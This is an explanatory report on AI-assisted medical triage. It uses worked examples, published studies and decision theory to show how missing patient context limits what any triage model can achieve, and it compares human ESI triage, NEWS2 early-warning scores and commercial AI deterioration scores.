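# AI triage that sees the request but not the patient's condition

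## What does a triage system see, and what does it miss?

Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care, but does not diagnose them. It becomes necessary whenever more people ask for help than staff can see at once. Army surgeons sorted the wounded this way, and emergency departments adopted the practice in the mid-twentieth century. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, describe the job as ranking huge numbers of patients very quickly on "rather limited information", and they expect doctors and nurses to correct the ranking later.

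In most American emergency departments, a nurse does this with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale. Level I patients need attention immediately and level II patients within ten minutes, while levels III to V have no fixed time limit. The nurse asks what is wrong, takes a pulse and blood pressure, estimates how many kinds of test and treatment the visit will need, and picks a level. Software increasingly suggests or picks the level, sometimes before any staff member has met the patient. Some of this software follows fixed rules, some uses statistical models trained on past visits, and the newest uses language models, which work on free text. A triage agent is an AI system that assigns urgency and may also look things up, ask questions or route the case.

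In this report, the request is whatever reaches the system first, such as a typed message, a phone call, a referral letter, a test order, or one reading from a home device. The patient context is everything else that is true of the patient. How much of that context arrives with the request depends mostly on where triage happens.

### Where software now does the sorting

A triage system gets the least information from written messages. Medical assistants or care coordinators usually read a patient's message first and pass it on if it looks serious. Clinics that serve poorer patients are often short of these staff. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) say this shortage is why interest is growing in software that flags emergencies. They collected 2,000 text messages, averaging 28 words, from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance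 programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians reviewed each message and found a hazard in 8.2% of them.

In England the same shift is under way in general practice. Patients sent 2.7 million online consultation requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025, according to Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*. The health service is now adding an AI triage tool to its national app. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a service (a GP, a pharmacy, A&E, self-care) or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. In *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, published in July 2026, NHS England promises the tool to more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and to every app user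 by April 2028. A trial at one Sussex practice cut phone queues by 29%, though Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, points out that nobody has independently published that figure. The figure also does not measure whether the right patients were seen first.

A GP's referral letter to a hospital specialist contains more information, usually including the patient's diagnoses and medicines. But the letter describes the patient on the day of writing, and their condition may have changed by the time anyone ranks it.

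Emergency departments can add measurements. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues describe a tool used in three American departments. It takes in age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs (pulse, breathing rate, oxygen, temperature, blood pressure), the main complaint and a list of active medical problems. From these it predicts the risk of critical care, emergency surgery and admission. Within seconds it recommends a triage level, which the nurse may overrule. After the departments began using the tool, the share of visits assigned to the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Several of the authors work for Danaher Diagnostics or a related company, and the paper is about hospital finances, so it does not settle whether all of those patients were assigned the right level.

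On hospital wards, the software works mainly from measurements that nurses repeat through the day, and it alerts staff when a patient seems to be getting worse. In home monitoring, a blood pressure cuff or finger clip may send only a single number, with no accompanying text.

### Six layers of information

Two hypothetical patients send their clinic the same message: "I have a fever and feel tired." One is a healthy 25-year-old who most likely has a passing virus and can rest at home. The other had chemotherapy ten days ago. Chemotherapy often depletes the white blood cells that fight infection, and their count tends to be near its lowest around ten days after treatment. A fever may then be the only early sign of an infection that can quickly become fatal, so this patient needs to go to a hospital immediately.

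A triage system might have up to six layers of information about these two people.

| Layer | Healthy 25-year-old | Ten days after chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the request | "I have a fever and feel tired" | "I have a fever and feel tired" |
| Current observations | 38.3 °C, pulse 96 | 38.3 °C, pulse 96 |
| Diagnoses and medicines | None | Breast cancer, chemotherapy |
| Usual values | Resting pulse 82 | Resting pulse 64 |
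| Recent trend | Temperature falling since last night | Temperature up a degree in three hours |
| Care already given | None | Paracetamol two hours ago, no antibiotics |

Any system that has only the first layer must give both patients the same answer. Adding temperature and pulse does not distinguish them here, but one line of the medical history does. A short calculation can show that even a more capable model cannot recover that line from the seven words.

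The lower rows have subtler effects. A pulse of 96 is slightly above one patient's usual rate and far above the other's. Paracetamol lowers temperature, so a patient at 38.3 °C two hours after a dose would have a higher fever without it. Care already given can also make an alert less useful, since a warning of possible infection adds little once a ward team has started antibiotics.

Levin and colleagues' tool has the first two layers and part of the third. It uses medical problems but no list of medicines, and it leaves out the patient's usual values, the trend before arrival and treatment already under way. Research can have the same gap. *Unseen Insights*, a 2026 analysis of patient messages to eye clinics, did not link the messages to charts or appointments, so it could not verify how urgent individual messages had been.

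### Counting the mistakes

A triage system can under-triage a patient, rating them as less urgent than they are, or over-triage them, rating them as more urgent than they are. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 80 are urgent, close to the share that Basu and colleagues found. If software flags 64 of the urgent messages and 184 of the 920 that could have waited, it has under-triaged 16 patients and over-triaged 184.

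Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that the system flags, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it does not flag, here 736 of 920, also 80%. Basu and colleagues set 80% as the minimum they would accept on both measures from software working without a physician. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, here 64 of 248, or 26%. PPV falls as urgent cases become rarer. If only 10 of the thousand messages were urgent, the same software would flag 8 of them along with 198 non-urgent ones, and the PPV would drop to 4%.

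The last common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent case ranks above a randomly chosen non-urgent one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, computed AUROC for the ESI levels that nurses assigned in 418,025 emergency stays at one American hospital. Patients counted as urgent if they died or went to intensive care within a day. AUROC was 0.818 for patients aged 18 to 64 and 0.754 for those aged 80 and over. At the same ESI level, the older patients had about twice the risk of the younger ones. ESI levels can therefore rank patients fairly well within an age group even though the same level indicates a different risk for a 30-year-old than for an 85-year-old.

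A system's owner can usually reduce under-triage by accepting more over-triage. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit of the Swedish On Scene Injury* (2026) tested a model for ambulance crews on Norwegian trauma records, where under-triage was 56.0% and over-triage was 30.6%. At its most cautious setting, the model would have cut under-triage to 5.0% but raised over-triage to 61.0%.

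Under-triage and over-triage can both harm patients. An under-triaged patient with sepsis or a heart attack may get worse while waiting for treatment. Over-triage does less visible harm by crowding the department. Wandl and colleagues cite a study in which patients admitted during overcrowded periods had a 34% higher risk of dying within ten days.

### How often people get it wrong

Any judgement of triage software needs a human error rate for comparison. The largest study to provide one, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Nurses mistriaged 32.2% of the visits, rating 3.3% as less urgent than they were and 28.9% as more urgent.

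The team wrote rules that compare the nurse's level with what the patient turned out to need. A level III patient who then required a life-saving intervention counts as under-triaged. A level II or III patient who used fewer than two kinds of test or treatment counts as over-triaged. Clinicians who checked 200 records by hand agreed with the rules 96% of the time. The rules rely on hindsight, and a nurse at the door cannot know how the next six hours will go, so the one-third figure is not a count of careless decisions. By the study's stricter definition, only about a third of the under-triage was clinically meaningful.

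The 3.3% figure can also mislead, in the opposite direction, because it is a share of all visits, and most visitors are not critically ill. Among patients who did need a critical intervention, nurses assigned level I or II to 65.9% (the sensitivity) and a less urgent level to the rest. Some patients with septic shock got level III, and some with strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs got level IV. Specificity was 83.4%. The article also reports a positive predictive value of 3.3, which does not fit its other figures. Nurses placed 963,046 visits in the top two levels, and the stated sensitivity and specificity imply that about 11% of those patients needed a critical intervention. That low share is not in itself a failure, since level II is meant for people who might be in danger.

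Nurses' triage looks more accurate in newer research. Wandl and colleagues pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients and estimated the ESI's sensitivity at about 82%, with a specificity of 70.5% for early death and 81.7% for admission to intensive care. Much of the difference from Sax and colleagues' results probably comes from the definition of critical illness. Sax and colleagues included patients who needed certain urgent drugs and then recovered, whereas the pooled studies included only death or intensive care. Even at 82%, triage misses nearly one critically ill patient in five, and sensitivity for early death ranged from 46% to 100% across individual studies.

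Triage is less accurate for children. The medical news site MDedge reports that, of more than a million paediatric visits in the same Californian system, 34.1% were correctly triaged, 58.5% were over-triaged and 7.4% were under-triaged. The human baseline can also improve. In *Improving the Accuracy of ED Triage Using the Australasian Triage Scale*, a small audit from late 2025, the share of cases given the wrong category fell from 26.2% to 9.4% within weeks of staff training and changes to the department's systems.

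Comparable figures for software in ordinary use are scarce. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for studies of AI triage with real primary-care patients and found four, all of rule-based tools. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%. These ranges are close to the nurses' figures, but the studies defined the errors too differently to support a ranking. Three of the four also used a clinician's own triage decision as the reference label, the answer counted as correct, so a tool that copied every mistake the clinician made would have scored perfectly.

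One study directly compared a machine-learning model with nurses on a related task, predicting at triage which patients would be admitted to hospital. Across 46,912 visits, the model identified 70.8% of the admissions and the nurses identified 64.8%, according to a summary by the clinical reference service epocrates.

Nurses under-triaged some groups of patients more often than others. After adjusting for vital signs, age and many other factors, Sax and colleagues found that under-triage was 30% more likely in patients taking insulin or a sulfonylurea (a tablet that lowers blood sugar), 22% more likely in those with many other illnesses, and 37% more likely after a recent stay in intensive care. These facts are in the medical history, but the patient's complaint may not include them. Concentrated glucose, the emergency treatment for very low blood sugar, was the drug that most often showed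 that a level III rating had been too low, and more than half of the patients who received it were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea. The risk of under-triage was 15% higher in patients from outside the hospitals' own health plan. The researchers had less history on these patients, who may also differ from members in other ways. The risk was also 18.5% higher in Black patients than in White patients.

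By contrast, nurses were 14% less likely to under-triage patients who had received chemotherapy in the previous six months. Sax and colleagues offer no explanation. Plausibly, triage nurses learn to ask about cancer treatment and act on the answer at once, but rarely look further when a patient takes diabetes tablets. If so, a feverish patient at the desk is safer because the nurse asks about cancer treatment, but the patient's message does not mention it.

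## Can a better model make up for missing information?

Suppose 1,000 patients send a clinic the same message, "I have a fever and feel tired." Fifty of them recently had chemotherapy. Twenty of those 50 need urgent care, as do 19 of the other 950. These made-up numbers extend the earlier example of the two patients with fever.

The triage software receives only the words, so it has no basis for ranking any message above the rest. A language model may answer the same text differently on different runs, but that variation is random and unrelated to chemotherapy. On these messages, a keyword filter and the most capable model would both have an AUROC of 0.5.

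Some scores are still better than others. Let p be the share of senders who are urgent, here 39 in 1,000 or 3.9%, and let s be the risk score that the software gives to all of them. The average squared error, a standard measure of how far risk scores fall from what actually happened, is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

A better model can reduce (s − p)² to zero by giving a score of exactly 3.9%, the average risk of everyone who would send that message. No model can reduce p(1 − p), because it does not depend on s. The 3.9% score also doesn't match any patient's real risk, which is 40% for the chemotherapy patients and 2% for the others.

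### When a flag is worth raising

The clinic has to turn the score into a decision. We assume that missing one urgent patient is as bad as 25 false alarms, and that correct decisions carry no penalty.

| Policy | False alarms | Urgent patients missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 961 | 0 | 961 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 39 | 975 |
| Flag only chemotherapy patients | 30 | 19 | 30 + 475 = 505 |

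With the message alone, the clinic can use only the first two policies or a random mix of them, and flagging everyone costs slightly less. The third policy costs about half as much, but it requires a fact that isn't in the message.

These results follow from flagging a patient whenever that has a lower expected loss than not flagging them. For a patient with risk p, flagging has an expected loss of 1 − p, the chance of a false alarm, and not flagging has an expected loss of 25p. Flagging therefore has the lower expected loss when p exceeds 1/(1 + 25), or 3.85%. The pooled risk of 3.9% is above that threshold by only about a twentieth of a percentage point, so all 1,000 people are flagged.

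Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, trace this threshold to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who proposed it in the 1970s. They think few clinicians use it because it requires exact figures for harms that are hard to quantify. They suggest calculating (1 − p)/p instead and asking whether a missed case is worse than that many unnecessary interventions. In one example, a healthy woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and her chance of developing symptoms (p) is 6%, so the ratio is about 16. They doubt that leaving her untreated is 16 times as harmful as giving her needless antibiotics, so they would wait.

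For the pooled fever messages, the ratio is 24.6. Two sensible doctors could easily disagree about whether a missed patient is worth 24 false alarms or 26, and so adopt opposite policies. Once they know which patients had chemotherapy, the ratio is 1.5 for that group and 49 for everyone else. Any doctor whose figure lies between 1.5 and 49 would flag the first group and leave the second. Patient context therefore reduces the total harm from missed patients and false alarms, and makes the decision depend much less on a value judgement that nobody can settle.

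The policy that best balances missed patients against false alarms still misses some urgent patients. Flagging only the chemotherapy patients misses 19, while flagging everyone misses none. A clinic could catch those 19 by also flagging the other 950 people, but this would add 931 false alarms, or 49 for each urgent patient found. To find them with fewer false alarms, it would need more information, such as a rising pulse or a medicine that suppresses the immune system. Without it, a clinic that refuses to miss anyone has to flag all 1,000 people, and can use what it knows about chemotherapy only to decide whom to see first.

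### What one more fact is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected loss from the best decision without a fact, minus the expected loss from the best decision with it. For chemotherapy status, that is 961 − 505 = 456 per thousand messages, equivalent to a little under half a false alarm per message. If a false alarm takes 20 minutes of a nurse's time, checking the record or asking the patient would be worthwhile if it took up to nine minutes per message. Perfect knowledge of who is urgent would be worth 961, so chemotherapy status alone provides almost half of the possible gain.

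A fact that changes no decision has no value in this sense, however medically relevant it is. If the clinic considered a missed patient as bad as 60 false alarms, the threshold for flagging would fall to 1.6%. It would then flag even the patients at 2% risk, so knowing a patient's chemotherapy status would have no value.

*Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) applies the same idea to a shortage of past cases. It estimates how much benefit patients lose because a model's developers had too few cases to estimate risks accurately. More cases would improve those risk estimates, but they would not reveal which of the 1,000 senders had chemotherapy.

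### Telling model error from missing information

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) makes the same distinction between "learning error", which depends partly on the method and the number of training cases, and "irreducible error", which depends only on the outcome to be predicted and the inputs available. Irreducible error is irreducible only while the inputs stay the same. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example in which two groups overlap on one measurement but separate completely once a second is added.

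Extra inputs also have drawbacks. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a new fact lowers this kind of uncertainty on average but can raise it for a subgroup. For example, including the fact that a patient is on chemotherapy raises the estimated risk from 3.85% to 40%, which is more uncertain because it is much closer to 50%. The model also has to estimate the 40% from a small group. Fifty patients would give only a rough estimate, though easily good enough to show that the risk is above 3.85%.

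More training data does not solve every learning problem either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes uncertainty that remains however much data of the same kind a developer collects, and that only data from a different source can remove. This would happen at a clinic whose cancer patients all phone a separate hotline. Ten million more of the clinic's own messages would not help a model predict what happens to feverish chemotherapy patients, but a modest set of hotline records might.

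A tester can find out which problem a triage system has by keeping the model the same and changing what it receives. Bean, Payne and colleagues did this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, using three language models from 2024 and ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When members of the public acted out the same scenarios and typed their own messages, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. Because the models were the same, much of the drop must come from what people typed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 opened with incomplete information.

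The models in the same experiment also made errors that missing information cannot explain. Even with the full scenario, they recommended the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, although the three doctors who wrote the scenarios had agreed on every answer. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but they would still receive the same incomplete messages.

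Keeping the inputs fixed and testing a series of better models gives weaker evidence. If every new model stops at the same error rate, the inputs may contain no more useful information, or the models may all share a weakness. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that nobody can measure the practical limit directly. A plateau is still a reason to try new inputs.

Another test is whether doctors can distinguish between patients who look identical to the software. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Hospitals often rate such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points from nine items, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood tests. They sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups whose nine items were identical. Within a group, they write,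 "no function can distinguish patients". If doctors can tell which patients in a group will do badly, they must be using information outside the nine items.

The doctors' decisions to admit or discharge tracked later harm within the groups, but most groups held only a handful of people, so this evidence was suggestive at best. Alur and colleagues then formed seven larger groups that simple decision trees could not usefully divide further. On 724 new patients, the doctors' decisions still carried extra information. Some of it may have come from examining the patient. Some may also have come from the exact blood results, which doctors can read but the score rounds into bands. If so, software given the exact results could recover some of the doctors' advantage.

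The doctors had extra information but did not make better decisions overall than a rule based on the score. They admitted 86% of patients, catching 99% of those who went on to have a bad outcome but correctly sending home only 24% of those who did not. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught 98% and correctly sent home 33%. Adding the doctors' decisions to the seven-group model lowered its squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The information limit restricts what any system can achieve with its inputs, but a person or program with better inputs can still use them badly.

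### What the words give away

The strict argument covers only identical inputs, and patients seldom write identical messages. A chemotherapy patient might mention a "port", count days since the "last cycle", or report a temperature to the decimal point because a nurse told them to watch for 38 degrees. Each of these details makes chemotherapy more likely, even if the patient never mentions the treatment itself. A strong language model may catch most of these clues, including in messages where a keyword filter might miss them all. Alur and colleagues found that most patients were nearly unique even when described by only nine coarse items, and a paragraph of free text varies far more.

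A better model can make up for some missing information when the patient's words contain traces of it. Suppose half of the 50 chemotherapy patients, and no other patients, drop a hint that a strong model recognises. Suppose also that the chemotherapy patients who hint are as sick as those who do not. The model flags the 25 who hint, of whom 10 are urgent. The remaining 975 patients have a risk of 3.0%, which is below the threshold, so the clinic leaves them unflagged. The 15 false alarms and 29 missed patients give a total loss of 740. Without access to the record, the model achieves nearly half the reduction in loss that the record's chemotherapy field would have provided.

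The hints don't help patients who gave none. When everyone was flagged, all 20 urgent chemotherapy patients got a flag. Now the 10 whose messages contain no hints don't get one, because a capable model has learned that such messages are mostly safe. Results improve on average, but these 10 patients are worse off than before. How often real messages contain such hints has to be measured.

### Why the decisive fact goes missing

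When patients in the middle of cancer treatment don't mention it, the omission is often reasonable. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, compared GPT-4 with 17 Chinese oncologists on 4,257 written consultations. They suggest that existing patients leave out their treatment history because they assume, correctly, that their doctor knows it. When such a patient complains of nausea, the doctor thinks of chemotherapy and the chatbot suggests a change of diet. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, and the gap it has to explain is small. Where patients wanted help with a treatment decision, 3.1% of the chatbot's answers contained errors, compared with 2.0% of the doctors'.

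Other patients withhold information on purpose, or do not realise that it matters. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 American adults in two online samples. In the younger sample, 81% had at some time kept relevant information from a clinician, as had 61% of the sample aged 50 and over. The most common reason was to avoid a lecture, but "I didn't think it mattered" accounted for 39% of the omissions in the younger sample and 33% in the older one. People in worse health were somewhat more likely to have withheld something. This may partly be because the survey asked whether they had ever done it, and sick people see more clinicians.

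Patients may leave out more when they write to software. *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (University of Würzburg, 2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of a headache or flu-like symptoms for a reader they believed to be either a doctor or a chatbot. Reports for the chatbot were about a tenth shorter and were less useful for judging urgency. The researchers suspect that people expect a machine to ignore their individual circumstances. Older research points the other way. According to *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, people often fear judgement less when they talk to a computer and will tell it more private things. Both could be true, since a patient might admit to heavy drinking more readily to a chatbot and still not think to mention last week's infusion.

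The gaps in patients' requests follow a pattern, which makes the missing information harder to estimate. If a fault in the app deleted every tenth answer, the missing answers would resemble the rest, and a developer could estimate what was lost. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself or on something else that nobody recorded. This happens when a patient doesn't mention chemotherapy because the clinic already knows about it. Software that takes no mention of chemotherapy to mean "no chemotherapy" will then be wrong mainly about people who are having it.

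Missing data can also help a model when there is a pattern to what is missing. A family doctor who considers a patient's heart risk low may never order a cholesterol test, so a missing result suggests a slightly lower risk. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated 20,000 patients with one measurable risk factor and one hidden one. The measurement was missing for about half of them, and both factors affected whether it was missing. A model that used whether the measurement was missing as a predictor reached an AUROC of 0.699, better than the 0.663 of a model with complete measurements, because the missingness provided some information about the hidden factor.

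The advantage lasted only while the reasons for the missing data stayed the same. When Groenwold applied the model to patients whose measurements were missing purely by chance, its AUROC fell to 0.541, barely better than guessing. A triage system could fail in the same way when moved between clinics. If a receptionist at the first clinic asks every caller about cancer treatment and records the answer, a request that doesn't mention treatment probably comes from someone who isn't having any. A model trained there would still make that inference at a clinic where patients use an app that doesn't ask, although the omission would then be only weak evidence.

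## What do early-warning scores show about judging urgency from vital signs?

On a hospital ward, triage depends much less on what patients think to mention. Nurses measure the same few vital signs in everyone, and an early-warning score converts the readings into a points total that determines how quickly help comes. Hospitals have used such scores since the 1990s (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026, *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*). NHS England now requires one such score, NEWS2, in acute hospitals and ambulances. The scores therefore provide a long record of what happens when staff have accurate measurements but the score leaves out almost everything else about the patient.

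### How NEWS2 works

NEWS2 gives points for six vital signs and for whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) assigns the points as follows.

| Reading | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation, Scale 1 | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
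| Oxygen saturation, Scale 2 | 88–92%; 93% or more on air | 86–87%; 93–94% on oxygen | 84–85%; 95–96% on oxygen | 83% or less; 97% or more on oxygen |
| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, or not fully awake |
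| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The nurse uses only one of the two oxygen scales and adds up the points, for a total between 0 and 20. If the total is 1 to 4, a registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more. At 5 or 6, someone should review the patient urgently, usually a ward doctor or a nurse from the acute team. At 7 or more, a team with critical-care skills should give the patient an emergency assessment. A doctor also sees the patient if any single reading scores 3, even if the total is low.

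Adding up the points lets staff notice a patient with many slightly abnormal vital signs. Someone who scores 2 each for breathing, oxygen saturation, extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse and temperature has a total of 12, far into the emergency range, without any extreme reading.

### The same readings, two urgencies

Most patients belong on Scale 1. Scale 2 is for people with hypercapnic respiratory failure, whose lungs clear too little carbon dioxide. The usual cause is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Doctors aim to keep these patients' oxygen saturation at 88–92%, because giving them too much oxygen can make carbon dioxide build up dangerously in the blood.

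Suppose a man with chronic lung disease is breathing ordinary air, with an oxygen saturation of 90%, a breathing rate of 21 breaths a minute and a pulse of 95. His other readings are normal. On either scale, he gets 2 points for breathing rate and 1 for pulse. Scale 1 adds 3 points for oxygen saturation and Scale 2 adds none, so his total is either 6 or 3. With a 6 he should get an urgent review, while with a 3 the ward nurse decides what to do.

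The choice of scale matters again once treatment starts. Suppose a nurse responds to the total of 6 by giving the patient oxygen until his saturation reaches 96%, and his breathing and pulse stay the same.

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on air | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 96% on extra oxygen | 0 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 |

He seems to have improved slightly on Scale 1, but on Scale 2 the treatment has taken him from low risk to an emergency. The original 2012 score had only the first scale. Doctors warned that it could encourage staff to give such patients too much oxygen, so the Royal College of Physicians added Scale 2.

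The opposite mistake is also dangerous. If a patient with pneumonia and no such condition has the same readings, the correct total is 6, but a nurse who used Scale 2 would record 3.

The man's diagnoses would not settle which scale he needs, since many people with COPD do not have hypercapnic respiratory failure. The rules require a blood gas test, from this hospital stay or an earlier one, and a decision by a competent clinician, and a bedside monitor has neither. Even Scale 2 uses a range for a whole group of patients and ignores what is normal for this man. If his saturation falls from its usual 92% to 88%, it scores zero at both levels.

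### What the total leaves out

NEWS2 gives no points for age, diagnosis or medicines, although diagnosis can affect the choice of oxygen scale. Its developers considered including age but decided that the relation between age and the body's response to illness was too complex for a fixed number of points. They also left out patients' other conditions, including a weakened immune system, because they wanted a general score and expected the effects of those conditions to appear in the vital signs.

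That expectation fails for the two patients with fever from the earlier example. Both have a temperature of 38.3 °C and a pulse of 96, so each scores 2 if their other readings are normal. The Royal College of Physicians lists people on chemotherapy among those at higher risk of sepsis, and tells staff to suspect sepsis when someone at risk scores 5 or more. A chemotherapy patient who scores 2 is below that threshold.

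Points are also based on a standard range for each reading, whatever the patient's usual values. Some healthy people have a systolic blood pressure below 100 and get 2 points for it every time. A slow pulse can be a sign of fitness or the effect of a beta blocker, a common heart medicine that can also keep the pulse from rising when it otherwise would. Extra oxygen is the only treatment that counts toward the total. The total reflects a single set of readings, so a patient who has risen from 0 to 4 since breakfast has the same total as one who has been at 4 all week, although a nurse can follow the trend on the chart.

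NEWS2 has rules for missing context. If nobody knows whether a patient's confusion is new, staff must assume that it is, and without a confirmed blood gas result they must use Scale 1. Both rules accept over-triage to avoid under-triage, although the second can still lead to harmful oxygen treatment. Staff must also call for help whenever they are worried about a patient, whatever the total score. The designers could leave so much out of the score partly because they expected a trained person at the bedside, a safeguard that is lost when software triages on the total alone.

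### How well the scores predict

The first large test of the original NEWS used 198,755 sets of readings from 35,585 admissions to one British hospital. NEWS was better than 33 other scores at identifying patients who would have a cardiac arrest, go to intensive care unexpectedly or die within 24 hours. Some of NEWS's designers did the analysis, but independent teams have since tested it in many other places.

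The research on early-warning scores is of poor quality. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 95 studies that developed or tested a score and rated every one at high risk of bias. This means the studies' methods could have distorted their results, not that the scores fail. Many studies discarded patients with missing readings. A quarter of the tests on new data included fewer than 35 patients who got worse, although guidance calls for at least 100.

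Only about 15% of the tests on new data checked calibration, meaning whether a predicted risk matches how often the event happens. Most measured only how well a score ranked patients. Calibration matters most for groups that a score treats like everyone else. The elderly are often such a group, because only 13 of the 34 newly developed scores used age as an input. *One Score Fits All?*, a 2026 review, describes a Danish study in which NEWS underestimated the risk of death in patients over 80. Nguyen found a similar problem with the triage levels that American nurses assign. Scores also rank patients within the oldest group only moderately well. In *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*, Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026) tested five scores on 50,645 Italian patients. NEWS had the highest AUROC, but they rated all five only "fair".

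Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on the same patients, which avoids many of the problems of comparing separate studies. They used 362,926 stays at seven American hospital sites to test how well each score predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Three of the scores (NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score) are simple points totals, and the other three are commercial AI products. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set each alert threshold to match the sensitivity of a NEWS total of 5 as closely as possible.

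| Score | Type | AUROC | PPV per reading | Stays with an alert | Deteriorating patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 17.3% | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 8.7% | 29.5% | 82.2% |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 9.5% | 31.8% | 84.2% |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 6.9% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 6.3% | 33.5% | 82.0% |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Points | 0.757 | 8.2% | 36.3% | 82.6% |

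The best AI score, eCART, would have flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS while missing 66 more of those who got worse. eCART uses dozens more inputs than NEWS, including the highest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours. Edelson and colleagues think such trends reduce false alarms from long-standing abnormalities, such as an irregular heartbeat that has not changed in years. But eCART also uses a more flexible statistical method, and the study did not separate the effect of the method from that of the extra inputs. At least one author is affiliated with AgileMD, the company that makes eCART.

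That conflict of interest has less bearing on the other surprising result, that NEWS did better than the Epic Deterioration Index. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) reports that hundreds of hospitals use the Epic index and gives it as an example of a model built on electronic records, which can include diagnoses and laboratory results as well as vital signs. Access to more of the record therefore did not guarantee a better score than NEWS, which is calculated by simple addition. The result may not hold everywhere, since the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS in two of three earlier studies that defined deterioration differently.

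NEWS2 ranked patients no better than NEWS, even though its second oxygen scale can halve a patient's total. One explanation is that few patients need that scale, so it hardly affects an AUROC calculated over 360,000 stays. The researchers also had to guess who belonged on it. They switched a patient to Scale 2 after a high carbon dioxide result during the same stay, so they missed anyone whose diagnosis came from an earlier admission.

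### What the wards got from the alerts

NEWS flagged 84% of the patients who deteriorated in the American study, but this counts an alert at any time earlier in the stay. In a quarter of cases the first alert came at least 110 hours before the patient deteriorated, and some of those alerts probably had little to do with the deterioration. In *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, Torvik, Nymo and colleagues (2025) looked only at the 24 hours before transfer. They reviewed 264 transfers at a Norwegian hospital, most of them to an intermediate unit a step below full intensive care. In 38% of the transfers, the patient's total score never reached 5 in that time.

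The misses depended heavily on the illness:

| Reason for transfer | Patients | Never reached 5 in the last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | 75 | 11 |
| Sepsis | 41 | 7 |
| Irregular heart rhythm | 25 | 13 |
| Internal bleeding | 19 | 13 |
| Kidney or electrolyte disease | 17 | 13 |
| Heart attack or unstable angina | 15 | 13 |

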